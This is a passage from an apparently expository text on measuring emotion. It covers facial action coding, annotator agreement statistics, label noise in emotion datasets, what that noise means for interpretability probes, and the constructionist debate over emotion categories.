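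Its developers compared images of different expressions, recorded the electrical activity of facial muscles, and stimulated the muscles electrically to see how the face changed. This produced a list of 33 to 44 AUs, depending on the version. A coder goes through a photograph, or a video frame by frame, and marks each AU as present or absent, often with an intensity from A (a trace) to E (the maximum). Coders use small visual cues to tell similar movements apart. For example, AU 6 and AU 7 both narrow the opening of the eye, but only AU 6 makes wrinkles beside the eye's outer corner.

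A coder would give the woman on the train AU 4 for her lowered brows and AU 24 for her pressed lips, whether she was furious or reading small print. FACS contains no emotion labels. The proposed matches between combinations of codes and emotions are in separate guidelines, which a researcher can reject and still use the codes.

Coding this neutrally takes a lot of time. Coders need about 100 hours of training and must reach at least .70 agreement with expert coding to be certified, according to *Assessing the convergent validity* (Skiendziel, Rösch and Schultheiss, 2019). They can then take up to two hours to code a minute of video. By contrast, *Training Deep Networks for Facial Expression Recognition with Crowd-Sourced Label Distribution* (Barsoum, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) puts the price of an emotion label from an online worker at one or two US cents. Researchers who need hundreds of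 thousands of labelled faces therefore tend to collect emotion words.

### Correcting agreement for chance

Raw agreement, the share of items that two coders label alike, can be misleading for rare movements. Two coders who each marked an AU on 5 of 100 faces at random would still agree on about 90 of them, because both would leave most faces unmarked.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

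Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, and *p*ₑ is the agreement we would expect if each coder used each label at the same rate but chose independently of the other coder. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

Suppose two coders check 100 faces for AU 4. Both mark it present on 10 faces and absent on 80, and each coder alone marks it on another 5. They agree on 90 faces, so *p*ₒ is 0.90. Each has marked 15 faces in all and left 85 unmarked. By chance, both would mark a given face with probability 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225, and both would leave it unmarked with probability 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225. Adding these gives *p*ₑ = 0.745, so

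κ = (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) = 0.155 / 0.255 ≈ 0.61.

The figure is lower than 90 per cent because the coders agreed about only 10 of the 20 faces on which at least one of them saw a lowered brow.

Kappa depends on how common the movement is. If both coders had marked AU 4 on 45 faces and left 45 unmarked, with the same 10 disagreements, raw agreement would still be 0.90 but kappa would be 0.80. A low kappa for a rare AU therefore does not necessarily mean that the coders were careless.

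### How well coders agree on movements

For the first two decades of FACS, researchers knew little about how reliably coders recorded individual AUs in spontaneous expressions. Sayette, Cohn and colleagues (2001), in *A psychometric evaluation of the Facial Action Coding System*, examined this using video from three laboratory studies that had used smells, social stress and cues for nicotine craving to provoke reactions. Two certified coders scored the faces independently. Their agreement was good to excellent overall on whether an AU occurred, how strong it was and when it happened.

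Coders agree less on less controlled material. Le Mau and colleagues reported a median match score of 0.71 for their photographs of actors, which is not equivalent to a kappa of 0.71 because match scores are not corrected for chance. The score comes from the roughly one third of the photographs that more than one person coded. The median was 0.77 for surprise scenarios but only 0.57 for fear and 0.53 for sadness, and they acknowledge that agreement was lower than ideal.

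Some of the apparent variation in how actors portray fear may come from differences between coders. In the paper's main result, the actors' fear poses matched the proposed fear face with a median score of 0.44, but two coders describing the *same* fear photograph matched each other at only 0.57.

Hyniewska, Sato and colleagues (2019), in *Naturalistic Emotion Decoding From Facial Action Sets*, used even more natural material, hidden-camera footage of airport passengers reporting lost luggage. One certified coder scored 39 clips and a second checked 12 per cent of the videos. Their mean frame-by-frame kappa was 0.66, but for AU 20, which stretches the lips sideways, it was only between 0.21 and 0.40. AU 20 is one of two movements in one version of the proposed fear face, so anyone looking for that face in natural video must rely on a code that even certified coders find difficult.

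A reported average also depends on how researchers handle disagreements. In *Mapping spontaneous facial expression in people with Parkinson's disease* (2017), Gunnery, Naumova and colleagues had a second coder score two of their eight participants. The coders could not reach acceptable agreement on AU 14, a dimpling of the mouth corner, so they discussed it until they agreed. The mean kappa of 0.74 includes the codes they settled this way. Averages can also hide large differences between AUs. For posed expressions, Le Mau and colleagues cite kappas for individual AUs that range from 0.04 to 0.92.

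### How well coders agree on emotions

*AffectNet* is one of the most popular image collections for training networks to recognise facial expressions. Mollahosseini, Hasani and Mahoor (2017) built it by searching the internet for phrases such as "joyful girl" and "furious young lady". They hired and trained 12 annotators, who labelled about 450,000 images with one of seven emotions or as "neutral", "none of these", "uncertain" or "no face". The budget allowed only one annotator for most images. On the 36,000 images that two people labelled, the two agreed 60.7 per cent of the time.

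We can estimate kappa to compare this with the figures for AUs. If the double-labelled images had the same mix of categories as the whole collection, chance agreement would be about 19 per cent and kappa would be roughly 0.5. Even that kappa includes the easy judgement that an image contains no face.

Agreement is harder to reach on text. For *GoEmotions*, Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues (2020) had raters label about 58,000 Reddit comments with any of 27 emotions or "neutral". On 94 per cent of the comments, at least two raters shared a label. This figure is high partly because one shared label was enough, and each comment had three raters, or five if no two of the first three agreed on a label. The kappas for individual emotions average only 0.29, ranging from 0.10 for grief to 0.75 for gratitude.

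| Category | Faces in AffectNet: agreement | Comments in GoEmotions: kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 62% | 0.31 |
| Disgust | 68% | 0.24 |
| Fear | 61% | 0.39 |
| Happiness or joy | 80% | 0.30 |
| Sadness | 70% | 0.34 |
| Surprise | 67% | 0.33 |

The two columns use different scales, so only the order within each is comparable. Fear has the lowest agreement of the six for faces and the highest for comments. Happiness has by far the highest agreement for faces but is near the bottom for comments. One likely reason is that agreement about an emotion depends partly on which other words raters can choose. AffectNet, like most of the older experiments on faces, offered only one pleasant emotion, while the Reddit raters could choose among joy, excitement, amusement, love and several more.

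In *Label quality in AffectNet*, Kim and Wallraven (2021) asked 13 people to relabel 800 AffectNet faces, 100 from each of eight categories, deliberately choosing faces that looked confusing. Only 17 per cent of the 10,400 new votes matched the original label, barely above the 12.5 per cent expected from random guessing. The new votes shifted heavily towards "neutral" and "happy". Because the faces were chosen to be confusing, the result is weak evidence about the average AffectNet label, but it does show that a single annotator's label can be unreliable on a difficult face.

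The same 13 people agreed much more about *valence*, or how pleasant or unpleasant an expression was. Their valence ratings had an average correlation of .87, compared with .55 for their patterns of category choice. Their ratings of *arousal*, or how excited or calm the person seemed, agreed no more closely than their category choices, at .47.

### How coders can agree and be wrong

A kappa of 0.6 is better evidence for the label "lowered brows" than for the label "anger." If two coders agree that a muscle has moved, researchers can in principle check this by recording the muscle's electrical activity, as the developers of FACS did. Researchers have no comparable check on whether the person is angry, so agreement between coders is often the only evidence for that label, and coders can agree because they share a convention.

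High agreement can come from a shared convention about what each emotion looks like. For the photographs that Skiendziel and colleagues used, 80 people imitated standard reference pictures of six emotions. They practised in a mirror, were coached by an experimenter, and tried again if a face did not resemble the reference picture closely enough. Two certified coders then reached .83 agreement on the AUs in a sample of 50 photographs, and a commercial program, FaceReader, named the intended emotion for 80 per cent of the emotional expressions. These are good results for a test of whether software can recognise the standard poses. They would have been just as good if none of the 80 people had felt anything, because the posers and the software both followed the same convention.

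The short lists of emotion words that inflate observers' scores can also create agreement between coders. Two coders who think a man looks determined may both choose "anger" as the nearest option, even though neither thinks he looks angry.

AffectNet's annotators could answer that a face showed none of the eight expressions, and were supposed to do so for people who looked bored, tired or focused, among other things. When one annotator gave this answer, the second agreed only 10 per cent of the time. In 84 per cent of cases the second chose one of the eight, most often "neutral" (23 per cent) or "anger" (17 per cent). Without the "none" option, the first annotator would also have had to choose an expression, and a doubtful face could have been recorded as an ordinary example of anger. Le Mau and colleagues suspect that their own list of 13 emotions had a similar effect, and expect that free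 labelling would have lowered their estimates of consistency and specificity.

People may find it hard to describe mental states without a list of labels. Before coding the luggage videos, Hyniewska and colleagues asked office staff to mark where a passenger's mental state changed and describe each state in their own words. The first two found this extremely difficult, partly because they had no emotion labels to guide them. A third said the passengers were simply talking and had no change of state to mark. The researchers turned instead to four people with relevant experience or interests, and kept only the moments that their judges agreed showed a single state.

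Dropping difficult material is sensible for obtaining clear examples, but the selection itself raises agreement. Demszky and colleagues removed several emotions after pilot rounds, including boredom, doubt and calmness, because raters disagreed about them or seldom chose them. They acknowledge that this partly explains the agreement in the final data. Boredom may be just as real as gratitude, but English speakers have a standard way of expressing gratitude, and raters can recognise "thank you so much" without knowing whether the writer means it.

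### When disagreement is informative

Not every disagreement is an error. A face can be ambiguous, and a person can be both angry and disgusted. Coders may also draw a boundary in different places. GoEmotions defines annoyance as "mild anger, irritation", so two raters can correctly agree on what a comment expresses and still disagree about whether it is strong enough to count as anger. Such disagreements lower the kappas for the two categories, which are 0.31 and 0.19.

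One response is to keep the whole spread of answers. Barsoum and colleagues did this with FER2013, a set of about 36,000 small grey photographs whose original labels they described as only about 65 per cent accurate. They had ten online workers label each face with one of eight options, and called the new set FER+. Suppose that six workers choose "anger" for a face and four choose "disgust". The usual practice is to record "anger" and discard the minority. Barsoum and colleagues instead tried training a network to make the following quantity small:

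−Σ *p*ₖ log *q*ₖ

Here *p*ₖ is the share of workers who chose emotion *k*, and *q*ₖ is the probability the network gives it. For this face, the best output is 0.6 for anger and 0.4 for disgust. If the label were "anger" alone, the best output would be 1 for anger.

Networks trained on the full spread of coders' answers beat those trained on only the majority label by more than one percentage point in accuracy. The gain is small, but the test counted only the majority label as correct, which gave an advantage to the networks trained on that label. The minority answers evidently carried some information about the faces.

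Barsoum and colleagues also examined how many workers it takes to label a face. The majority label from three workers matched the majority label from all ten on only 46 per cent of faces. This rose to 67 per cent with five workers and above 80 per cent with seven. Some of the rise is inevitable, because a larger group makes up more of the ten. The figures show how many workers it takes to get a stable label, but a stable label can still be wrong.

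The new labels also raised networks' measured accuracy. Kim and Wallraven cite accuracies of about 70 per cent with the original FER2013 labels and 90 per cent with FER+, though some of the improvement may come from better networks. But the photographs were the same, and the relabelling added no information about what the people in them felt.

### What label errors do to a probe

If annotators make random mistakes, a probe will look worse than it is. The *reliability* of a set of scores is the share of their variance that does not come from random error. Suppose a researcher correlates a probe's readings with annotators' ratings of anger, and that the errors in each are random and independent. Random error makes the ratings more spread out without making them vary any more closely with the readings, so the correlation shrinks:

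*r*(observed) = *r*(true) × √(*R*₁ × *R*₂)

If the true correlation is 0.80 and the reliabilities are 0.6 for the ratings and 0.9 for the readings, the researcher will observe a correlation of 0.80 × √(0.6 × 0.9), or about 0.59. Someone who knows the reliabilities can divide the observed correlation by √(0.6 × 0.9) to recover 0.80.

Averaging ratings from more annotators also increases reliability. Cohn and De la Torre point out that combined ratings can be highly reliable even when individual raters are noisy. By a standard formula, the average of *k* raters, each with reliability *R*, has a reliability of *kR* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*R*). For ten raters with a reliability of 0.3, that is 0.81.

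A network can match an annotator's labels more often than a second annotator does. *A comparative study of emotion recognition methods using facial expressions* (2022) points out that annotators agree on 50 to 70 per cent of images in most AffectNet categories, which is close to the accuracy of networks trained on the collection. This similarity does not show that the networks have done as well as the labels allow. If two annotators were each independently right 78 per cent of the time and never gave the same wrong label, they would agree on about 61 per cent of images. A perfect network would score 78 per cent against either of them.

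All of these calculations assume that annotators make their mistakes independently. Suppose instead that the variance in anger ratings comes from three unrelated sources: 40 per cent from how angry people are, 40 per cent from a convention that all annotators share, such as rating heavy brows as angry, and 20 per cent from random error. Two annotators' ratings will then correlate .80, because both sets of ratings reflect the same anger and the same convention.

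A unit that responds perfectly to heavy brows and not at all to anger would have a correlation of √0.4, or 0.63, with the ratings. If the researcher treats the agreement of 0.80 as the reliability of the ratings and divides 0.63 by √0.80, the corrected correlation is 0.71, even though the true correlation between the unit and anger is zero. The correction removes random error but not the annotators' shared convention, so it estimates how well the unit tracks what annotators have in common. Adding more annotators would not help, because averaging their ratings preserves whatever they share.

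Training adds to the problem because annotators' consistent mistakes do not cancel out over many examples, as random ones tend to. A probe fitted to labels with random mistakes can find nearly the right direction even if its score is modest. But if annotators consistently call heavy brows angry, a probe that learns to detect heavy brows will score better for it, including on new examples labelled by the same people.

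Test sets can also contain conventions from elsewhere. When two AffectNet annotators disagreed and one of them had chosen the emotion in the original search phrase, Mollahosseini and colleagues used that label for the test set. This settled about 30 per cent of the disagreements, and they settled the rest at random. A network's score on those images therefore partly measures how well its labels match the search engine's results.

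### Agreement on the names of features

Researchers can also test whether several labellers give an SAE feature the same name when they see the same examples but not one another's answers. As with faces, somebody then has to decide whether "anger", "hostility" and "insults" count as the same answer. A short list of permitted names would make the answers easy to compare, but labellers might then all choose "anger" for a feature that responds to complaints if "complaints" is not on the list.

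Agreement also depends on which examples the coders see. Kim and Wallraven chose confusing faces and found very little agreement with the original labels. People usually name a feature from the examples that activate it strongly, which are likely to be the clearest. Labellers could agree completely about those examples without knowing what the feature responds to when it is moderately active.

Automated methods can test a feature's name against the feature's activity, as well as against other labellers' judgments. One language model proposes a name from a set of examples, and a second model uses only that name to predict how active the feature will be on new text. The researcher compares these predictions with the feature's actual activity. This resembles checking a FACS coder against the electrical activity of a muscle, because the measurement can show that a label is wrong even if every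 labeller agrees on it.

Agreement between coders is still weak evidence for one name over another. Anger, insults and unfair treatment often occur in the same passages, so all three names might predict a feature's activity almost equally well. Two language models trained on much the same text may also make the same associations, in which case their agreement on "anger" is like that of two coders trained from the same manual. To tell which name fits best, a researcher needs text in which the three don't all occur together, such as a calm letter from someone who is furious, a joking insult between friends, or an account of an injustice that the victim has not noticed.

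## What do constructionists claim about emotion categories?

Coders can agree that a face looks angry because they have learned the same convention. Psychologists who hold the *constructionist view* think an event becomes an instance of anger when a brain uses learned categories to group it with other events, both in the angry person and in anyone watching. They deny that all instances of anger share a bodily or neural pattern that the word "anger" could name.

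The most developed version of constructionism is the *theory of constructed emotion*, by Lisa Feldman Barrett and her collaborators. In *Constructionist Approaches to Emotion in Psychology and Related Fields*, Barrett and Lida contrast it with "typological" theories, whose proponents assume that people everywhere have the same set of emotion types and look for the features that define each one. Their leading example is the basic emotion view.

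### How a brain constructs an instance of emotion

Most psychologists accept that the brain assembles each memory or perception from more basic ingredients as it occurs. Barrett and Lida think the same is true of emotions, and they explain the process in terms of bodily regulation and prediction.

A brain has to keep the body supplied with energy, oxygen and water, and preparing for a need works better than correcting a shortage. For example, the brain can raise a person's blood pressure as she starts to stand up, so that she doesn't get dizzy. This predictive regulation, called *allostasis*, requires guesses about what will happen next and what the body's sensations mean. Barrett and Simmons (2015) describe these guesses as Bayesian, meaning that past experience gives each possible cause of a sensation a prior probability, which incoming signals then correct.

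Suppose a tenant's phone rings and she sees her landlord's name. According to the theory, her brain draws on similar earlier occasions, many of which ended in arguments, and it speeds up her heart and readies her to speak sharply before she has heard a word. Those occasions act as a category that her brain makes up for the moment, and they shape both what her body does and how her racing heart feels to her. If they are occasions of anger, this is an instance of anger, but the same heartbeat could have been part of fear if her brain had drawn on occasions of dread. Categorising therefore helps produce the emotion rather than naming it afterwards.

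This differs from the constructionist account that the psychologist James Russell proposed in 2003, in which an emotion arises when a person has a feeling with some degree of pleasantness (valence) and excitement (arousal) and then makes sense of it as, say, anger. Barrett's 2006 theory also put the feeling first. Barrett and Lida now reject that order. They regard valence and arousal as features that the brain computes while it makes sense of an event, not as the raw material of emotion.

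Some critics still describe the earlier version. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* says that Barrett sees emotions as built from "core affect" and context, and objects that her emphasis on sensations from inside the body conflicts with the evidence. It favors Edmund Rolls's theory, in which emotions are states produced by rewards and punishers that give an animal its goals. Even if this objection to Barrett's account of how brains make emotions is correct, her claim that the instances of a category have no common signature could still be true.

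In *Functionalism Cannot Save the Classical View of Emotion*, Barrett calls emotions mental features that the brain's physical structure produces. She denies that they are part of that structure's basic design, but not that they are real. She compares them to planets. Celestial bodies exist whatever anyone thinks, but which of them count as planets depends on human concepts, which is why astronomers could reclassify Pluto without any change in Pluto itself.

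### One category, many different instances

Barrett and Lida complain that psychologists use "anger" both for a single event, such as the tenant's outburst, and for the whole group of such events. A finding about one is easily mistaken for a finding about the other.

Constructionists think instances of an emotion are alike only in the purpose they serve, whereas apples, for example, are alike physically. Food is also a category based on purpose. A dandelion is food in a salad, a weed in a lawn and a flower in a bouquet, and nobody could tell which by examining the plant. Barrett lists some of the goals that researchers have associated with anger, including overcoming an obstacle, winning a competition, answering an unfair act and appearing powerful. A person might shout in pursuit of one goal, smile coldly for another and sit very still for a third.

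Constructionists compare an emotion category to a biological population, whose members differ from one another. The average member is a statistical summary that may match no individual. Instances of an emotion vary systematically with the situation, the person and the culture, and constructionists want to measure and explain this variation.

Barrett and Lida apply the idea beyond emotion. They note that the "b" in "bad" differs acoustically from the "b" in "bed", and that two scowls that look identical can come from different muscle activity because people's facial anatomy differs. Even a code for lowered brows therefore groups physically different events, so the difference between movement and emotion categories is one of degree. People build speech recognition systems even though "b" is an abstract category, and the abstractness of anger is not in itself a reason to give up on detecting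 it. But a detector trained on one kind of instance may miss others.

### The argument from missing signatures

*Don't give up on basic emotions* quotes a statement by Barrett from 2006 of the view she opposes, that emotion categories are "recognized, rather than constructed, by the human mind". Her case against it comes down to a short argument:

1. If anger has its own evolved mechanism, instances of anger should share a signature that is consistent and specific.
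2. Faces, bodies and brains show no such signature.
3. So anger is not a kind with its own mechanism.

The argument is valid, so a defender of the basic emotion view has to reject a premise. The evidence on faces supports Barrett, since people feeling an emotion make the movements proposed for it too rarely, and those movements are not specific enough to that emotion.

Bodily measures such as heart rate and skin temperature vary in a similar way. Azari, Westlin and colleagues (2020) explain in *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain* that this happens because the heart has to support whatever the person is doing, and a frightened person may run, freeze or attack. Several studies have reported bodily patterns that distinguish emotions, but the patterns for a given emotion differ between studies, even when the methods, stimuli and population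 are the same.

van Heijst, Kret and Ploeger (2025), in *Basic emotions or constructed emotions*, who belong to neither camp, agree that nobody has found a specific pattern for broad categories such as anger. They add that a 2010 review did find specific patterns for narrower types, such as anger that makes a person withdraw. Barrett regards finer typologies as a way of protecting the theory from bad news. They need not be, if researchers specify the types in advance and find them again in new data. "Jade" turned out to cover two different minerals, each of them a perfectly good kind. If "anger" is like "jade", constructionists are right about the word and basic emotion theorists are right that evolved kinds lie somewhere beneath it.

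The brain seems the most likely place to find an emotion's signature. According to *Identifying Emotions on the Basis of Neural Activation*, by Kassam and colleagues, more than 200 papers had used scanners to look for the neural correlates of emotional experience. Meta-analyses found no region that was consistently and exclusively active in one emotion. Van Heijst and colleagues note that reviewers have reached different conclusions from some of the same evidence, and that some meta-analyses report distinct, though overlapping, patterns of regions for each basic emotion. But hardly anyone now expects to find an anger centre, and Kassam and colleagues suggested looking instead for a "neural signature of anger" spread across many areas.

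### What brain classifiers detect

Their method, *multivoxel pattern analysis*, is the closest precedent for probing a neural network. A scanner divides the brain into thousands of small blocks called voxels and records a signal related to blood oxygen in each. Participants watch films, listen to music or imagine scenes that the researchers expect to evoke particular emotions. Each trial yields a list of numbers, one per voxel, and a label such as "fear". As with a probe, the researchers fit a classifier to some trials and test it on the rest. If it does better than chance, they may describe the pattern it learned as the emotion's signature or "fingerprint".

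In *Multivoxel Pattern Analysis Does Not Provide Evidence to Support the Existence of Basic Emotions* (2017), Clark-Polner, Johnson and Barrett argued that the neural fingerprints Saarimäki and colleagues had reported for six emotions are not evidence that basic emotions exist. They argued that a pattern that separates one category from another is an abstract summary of a varied population of instances and need not appear in any single instance.

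An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a scanner records ten brain locations as either active or quiet. Five of them are active in 60 per cent of anger trials and 40 per cent of fear trials, the other five have the reverse rates, and all ten vary independently. A classifier labels a trial "anger" if more than five locations are in the state more typical of anger, labels it "fear" if fewer than five are, and picks at random if exactly five are. It is right about 73 per cent of the time. The "anger pattern" it relies on has the first five locations active and the others quiet, but the full pattern occurs in only 0.6¹⁰ of anger trials, or about one in 165. With 20 such locations, accuracy rises to 81 per cent, while the full pattern occurs in only about one anger trial in 27,000.

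The example doesn't prove that anger lacks a signature. The data would look the same if every angry brain had exactly the anger pattern, every frightened brain had the opposite one, and the scanner misread each location 40 per cent of the time. A classifier's accuracy cannot distinguish a fixed signature behind noisy measurements from a varied population with no signature at all. Better measurement could, because it would reduce the noise but not the real variation.

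Interpretability researchers have the advantage of being able to read a network's activations exactly. If examples of anger differ along a probe's direction, the difference comes from the network, not from measurement error. But the direction, like the classifier's pattern, is still a summary of many examples.

A real fingerprint should also reappear from one study to the next. Azari and colleagues compared several of the best-known projects, each of which had reported a distinct pattern for each emotion, and found that the patterns did not match. The studies differed a great deal, which might explain some of the mismatch. Kassam and colleagues scanned ten people, who imagined scenes of their own for nine emotions, while Kragel and LaBar played films and music to 32 people. Azari and colleagues also mention that researchers align and process scans differently, and that scanners may be too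 insensitive. They doubt that methods explain all the variation, since a century of improvements has not reduced it much.

Even if a pattern did reappear, it might belong to the concept of an emotion and not to the emotional state. *More than labels*, a study of how the brain represents emotion words, points out that the regions whose activity reveals emotion categories overlap with those that process meaning. *Modality-specific brain representations during automatic processing of face, voice and body expressions* tested and rejected the idea that the brain represents a basic emotion in the same way whether it comes from a face, a voice or a body. An earlier study had found such shared representations in two regions, but it had told participants to label the emotions they perceived, so the shared pattern may have come partly from the labelling.

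### Sorting the same data without labels

Azari and colleagues asked what a computer would find in data about emotions without labels. They analysed each of three existing datasets in two ways. In the *supervised* analysis, a neural network learned to predict the emotion labels. In the *unsupervised* analysis, a clustering method grouped similar trials without seeing any labels and estimated the number of groups from the data.

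| Data | Accuracy with labels | Chance | Clusters found without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans of 16 people | 46% | 33% | One, two or three per person |
| Heart measures from 46 people | 47% | Differed by person | Number differed by person |
| Ratings of 908 film clips | 47% | 11% | Three |

For the brain scans, 16 participants listened to 180 short scenarios, 60 each for happiness, sadness and fear, and imagined themselves in them. Eight participants' scans formed a single cluster, six participants' formed two, and only two participants' formed three. When a participant's scans formed more than one cluster, each cluster contained a mixture of happy, sad and fearful trials.

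The heart data came from daily life. For 14 days, participants wore sensors that prompted them to describe what they were feeling, in their own words, whenever their heart rate changed markedly while they were not moving. This avoids assuming that everyone feels what the experimenter intended. A classifier distinguished the three emotion words each person used most slightly better than chance. Clustering the data without labels spread the same word over several clusters and put several words in the same cluster.

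Viewers had rated how each film clip made them feel on 14 scales, such as pleasantness and safety. A second group had chosen emotion words, which supplied nine labels. One of the three clusters combined adoration, aesthetic appreciation, awe, nostalgia, romance and sexual desire.

The above-chance scores show that the labels are related to something in the data. The clusters show only that emotion categories are not the most prominent division in these data. Recordings of French and Italian speakers might well cluster by vocal pitch rather than by language, although the two languages are quite distinct. Azari and colleagues write that emotion categories could be real and stable and still fail to appear as clusters if the data were too sparse or noisy, and they describe their study as a proof of concept rather than evidence for a particular theory.

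They tested the clustering on artificial brain data with three built-in categories. It beat chance even when the data contained far more noise than real scans do. But each artificial category had its own set of active regions, so the test shows that the method can find simple signatures like these, but is weaker evidence that it can find subtler ones.

Different clustering methods also give different results. When Azari and colleagues analysed viewers' choices among 34 emotion words, one method produced no clear set of groups and another suggested five. Cowen and Keltner had reported 24 to 26 categories in the same ratings. Removing the labels removes one human choice, but researchers still choose the measurements and the method.

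Unsupervised sorting sometimes finds categories that look like emotions. *Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression* (Adolphs, 2026) describes a study in which Dolensek and colleagues filmed the faces of mice and used a computer to cluster the movements. The clusters corresponded to the situations that had evoked the movements, and they correlated with activity in the insula, a region that probably registers sensations from the face. But some of the categories were pain and bitter or sweet tastes, which Adolphs doubts are emotions.

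### Does a mechanism need a signature?

The neuroscientist Ralph Adolphs wrote the 2019 review of the facial evidence with Barrett and three others, but he believes in evolved emotional states. He rejects the premise that such a state should have a consistent outward signature.

Adolphs is a *functionalist*: he defines emotions by what they do. He sees them as states that control behaviour at a level between reflexes, which are too rigid, and deliberate planning, which is too slow for someone facing a tiger. An emotional state takes priority over other behaviour, persists for a while and can vary in strength. It also generalises, because many causes can produce the same central state and that state can have many effects, whereas a reflex such as the knee jerk has one cause and one effect. For example, a tiger, a gunman or a hallucination can frighten the same person, who may then hide, run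 or fight.

A central emotion state would produce variable behaviour. In mice, a midbrain structure called the superior colliculus combines sights and sounds into a signal of threat. In response to this signal, another midbrain structure, the periaqueductal grey, makes the mouse freeze or run, depending on how close it is to shelter. One part of the periaqueductal grey is associated with freezing and a slower heart rate, and another with active defence and a faster one. An experimenter who measured only heart rate would find no consistent sign of danger, even though the mechanism is real. The premise that a real emotion mechanism has a consistent signature is therefore false for outward signs. It is more plausible for the central mechanism itself, but that mechanism may be small and deep in the brain, where an ordinary human brain scan could miss it.

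Barrett had answered an earlier version of this argument. She objects that functionalists stipulate what an emotion is for rather than discover it. A researcher who shocks a rat and measures how long it freezes learns about fear only if he has already decided that shocks cause fear and that fear causes freezing. She would say that certain neurons help produce freezing, which occurs in some instances of fear but not others. She also considers the theory unfalsifiable. If no evidence from faces, heartbeats or brain regions ever counts against a hidden central state, belief in it is closer to ideology than to science.

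The charge of unfalsifiability seems too strong against Adolphs's version, because he names circuits that experimenters can stimulate or damage to test his claims. The charge of stipulation is stronger, because such experiments can show that a circuit controls defence but not that "fear" is the right name for it. Defence against predators and defence against members of the same species depend on different regions of the periaqueductal grey, although English speakers would call both fear. Adolphs excludes hunger, thirst and pain from the emotions, but grants that the line between true emotions and simpler states may turn out to be a matter of convention.

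Adolphs also explains the whole dispute by separating emotional *states* from emotion *concepts* and from conscious *experiences* of emotion. He thinks that Barrett has a theory of concepts. His main evidence is a patient, S.M., who had lost the amygdala on both sides of her brain. She did not learn to fear a signal that came before something unpleasant, she handled snakes and spiders, and she seemed not to feel afraid. Yet she could describe well what frightens people and how they behave when afraid. Adolphs writes that in this respect she had just what a large language model would have. S.M. is a single patient, but her case shows that a person can have a working concept of fear while lacking much of the state.

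### An attempted reconciliation

van Heijst and colleagues drew the line in a similar place. They used four questions that the biologist Niko Tinbergen proposed for any trait: how it works, how it develops in an individual, what it is good for and how it evolved. They defined *emotion* as the body's regulatory response to an outside event, and *feeling* as the mental representation of the resulting changes in the body. On these definitions, basic emotion theories are mainly about how emotion evolved, and the theory of constructed emotion is mainly about how feeling works. The two sides would then be studying different things, and they already agree that emotions guide useful action.

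In *The Theory of Constructed Emotion*, sixteen constructionists (Barrett, Atzil and colleagues, 2025) rejected the proposed division of emotion into objective bodily states and subjective feelings, saying it fundamentally misrepresents their theory. They called the two approaches "intrinsically irreconcilable" because they start from incompatible assumptions and need different methods of evaluation.

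In their rejoinder, *Beyond right and wrong*, van Heijst, Ploeger and Kret (2025) declined to argue about which side was right. They accepted that feeling depends on emotion but held that emotion can occur without feeling. They also suggested that researchers could work without the disputed categories by following a single movement across species and contexts. Drawing back the lips, for example, seems to serve as appeasement in aggressive encounters among many primates, including humans, even though people smile with many different feelings.

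Constructionists have good reason to reject the label "theory of feeling". In their account, the brain prepares the body and gives the event its meaning in one process, so there is no complete bodily emotion that is interpreted afterward. The proposed definitions also don't settle the main empirical question of whether the body's regulatory responses fall into a few evolved types that match words such as "anger" and "fear". Basic emotion theorists say they do, at least roughly, and constructionists disagree.

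### What a system would learn from human labels

If instances of anger have so little in common physically, something else must hold the category together. Frye and Lindquist think conceptual knowledge does this, and that language is crucial to that knowledge. They cite the psychologist William Hunt, who wrote in 1941 that the only universal element in an emotional situation was the word people used to report it. Lindquist (2022) argues that groups pass on emotion categories culturally, much as they pass on other knowledge.

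A computer system could therefore learn these categories from people's labels or writing, without a body to regulate or evolved circuits. But the same would be true if the basic emotion view were correct, since people would also have words for evolved emotions and use them consistently. So a unit that responds to anger in a trained network is not evidence for either theory.

In *Bridging the behavior-neural gap*, Du, Lu and colleagues (2025) gave one model written descriptions of 2,180 emotional videos and another the videos themselves, then asked each model millions of times which of three items was the odd one out. When they summarised each model's choices with 30 dimensions, the videos fell into groups that largely matched human categories such as amusement and fear. The task supplied no emotion labels, but both models had learned from enormous amounts of human text, so the groups did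 not arise independently of human categories.

The video model's dimensions also predicted the brain activity of five viewers better than people's emotion ratings did. This may be because the model had information about everything on the screen, which emotion ratings leave out, rather than because it had found the brain's natural divisions. One of the areas where it did better was the high-level visual cortex. Shared concepts could also explain some of the match, since the viewers had grown up with the same emotion concepts as the people who wrote the models' training text.

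Words may matter less than constructionists expect. Van Heijst and colleagues describe an experiment in which American adults learned three emotion categories that have names in Japan, Thailand or Germany but not in the United States. Giving participants the names did not help them learn. If a language model can also learn such categories from the situations people describe, it may have units for emotions that English has no word for, and a search that starts from a list of English emotion words would not find them.

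## What have researchers found in vision networks that respond to facial expressions?

A network that learns emotion categories from people's labels could develop units for the facial movements behind the labels, for the pose that goes with each emotion word, or for something else that the labelled examples share. Researchers can test which of these a vision network has learned by changing one movement on a face and measuring how a unit responds. Since 2015 they have found many units that respond to expressions. A face can give evidence about a muscle movement, a named configuration, an observer's inference and the person's own emotional state, but none of these studies has evidence about the person's emotional state.

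Most of these studies use *convolutional networks*, which slide small patterns of weights, called *filters*, across an image and record how well each patch matches. Each filter produces one activation for each position, and some researchers count every position as a separate unit.

### Filters that resemble facial movements

Khorrami, Paine and Huang (2015), in *Do Deep Neural Networks Learn Facial Action Units When Doing Expression Recognition?*, examined a network whose only labels were emotion words. They trained it on CK+, a standard collection of 327 recordings of posed expressions, using the neutral first frame and the last three frames of each. This gave 1,308 images with eight labels. The network correctly labelled 95 per cent of images of people it had not seen in training.

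Researchers examined filters in the third layer of a network by finding the ten training images that activated each filter most, then working backwards through the network to the pixels responsible. Those pixels showed mouth corners, wrinkled noses and raised eyelids, although the network had never received labels for action units, the individual facial movements used to code expressions.

CK+ also records which AUs each person produced, so Khorrami and colleagues could check the resemblance. For each filter and each AU, they separated the images with the AU from those without it. They then compared the filter's activations in the two groups using the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*:

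Σ *q*ᵢ log(*q*ᵢ / *r*ᵢ)

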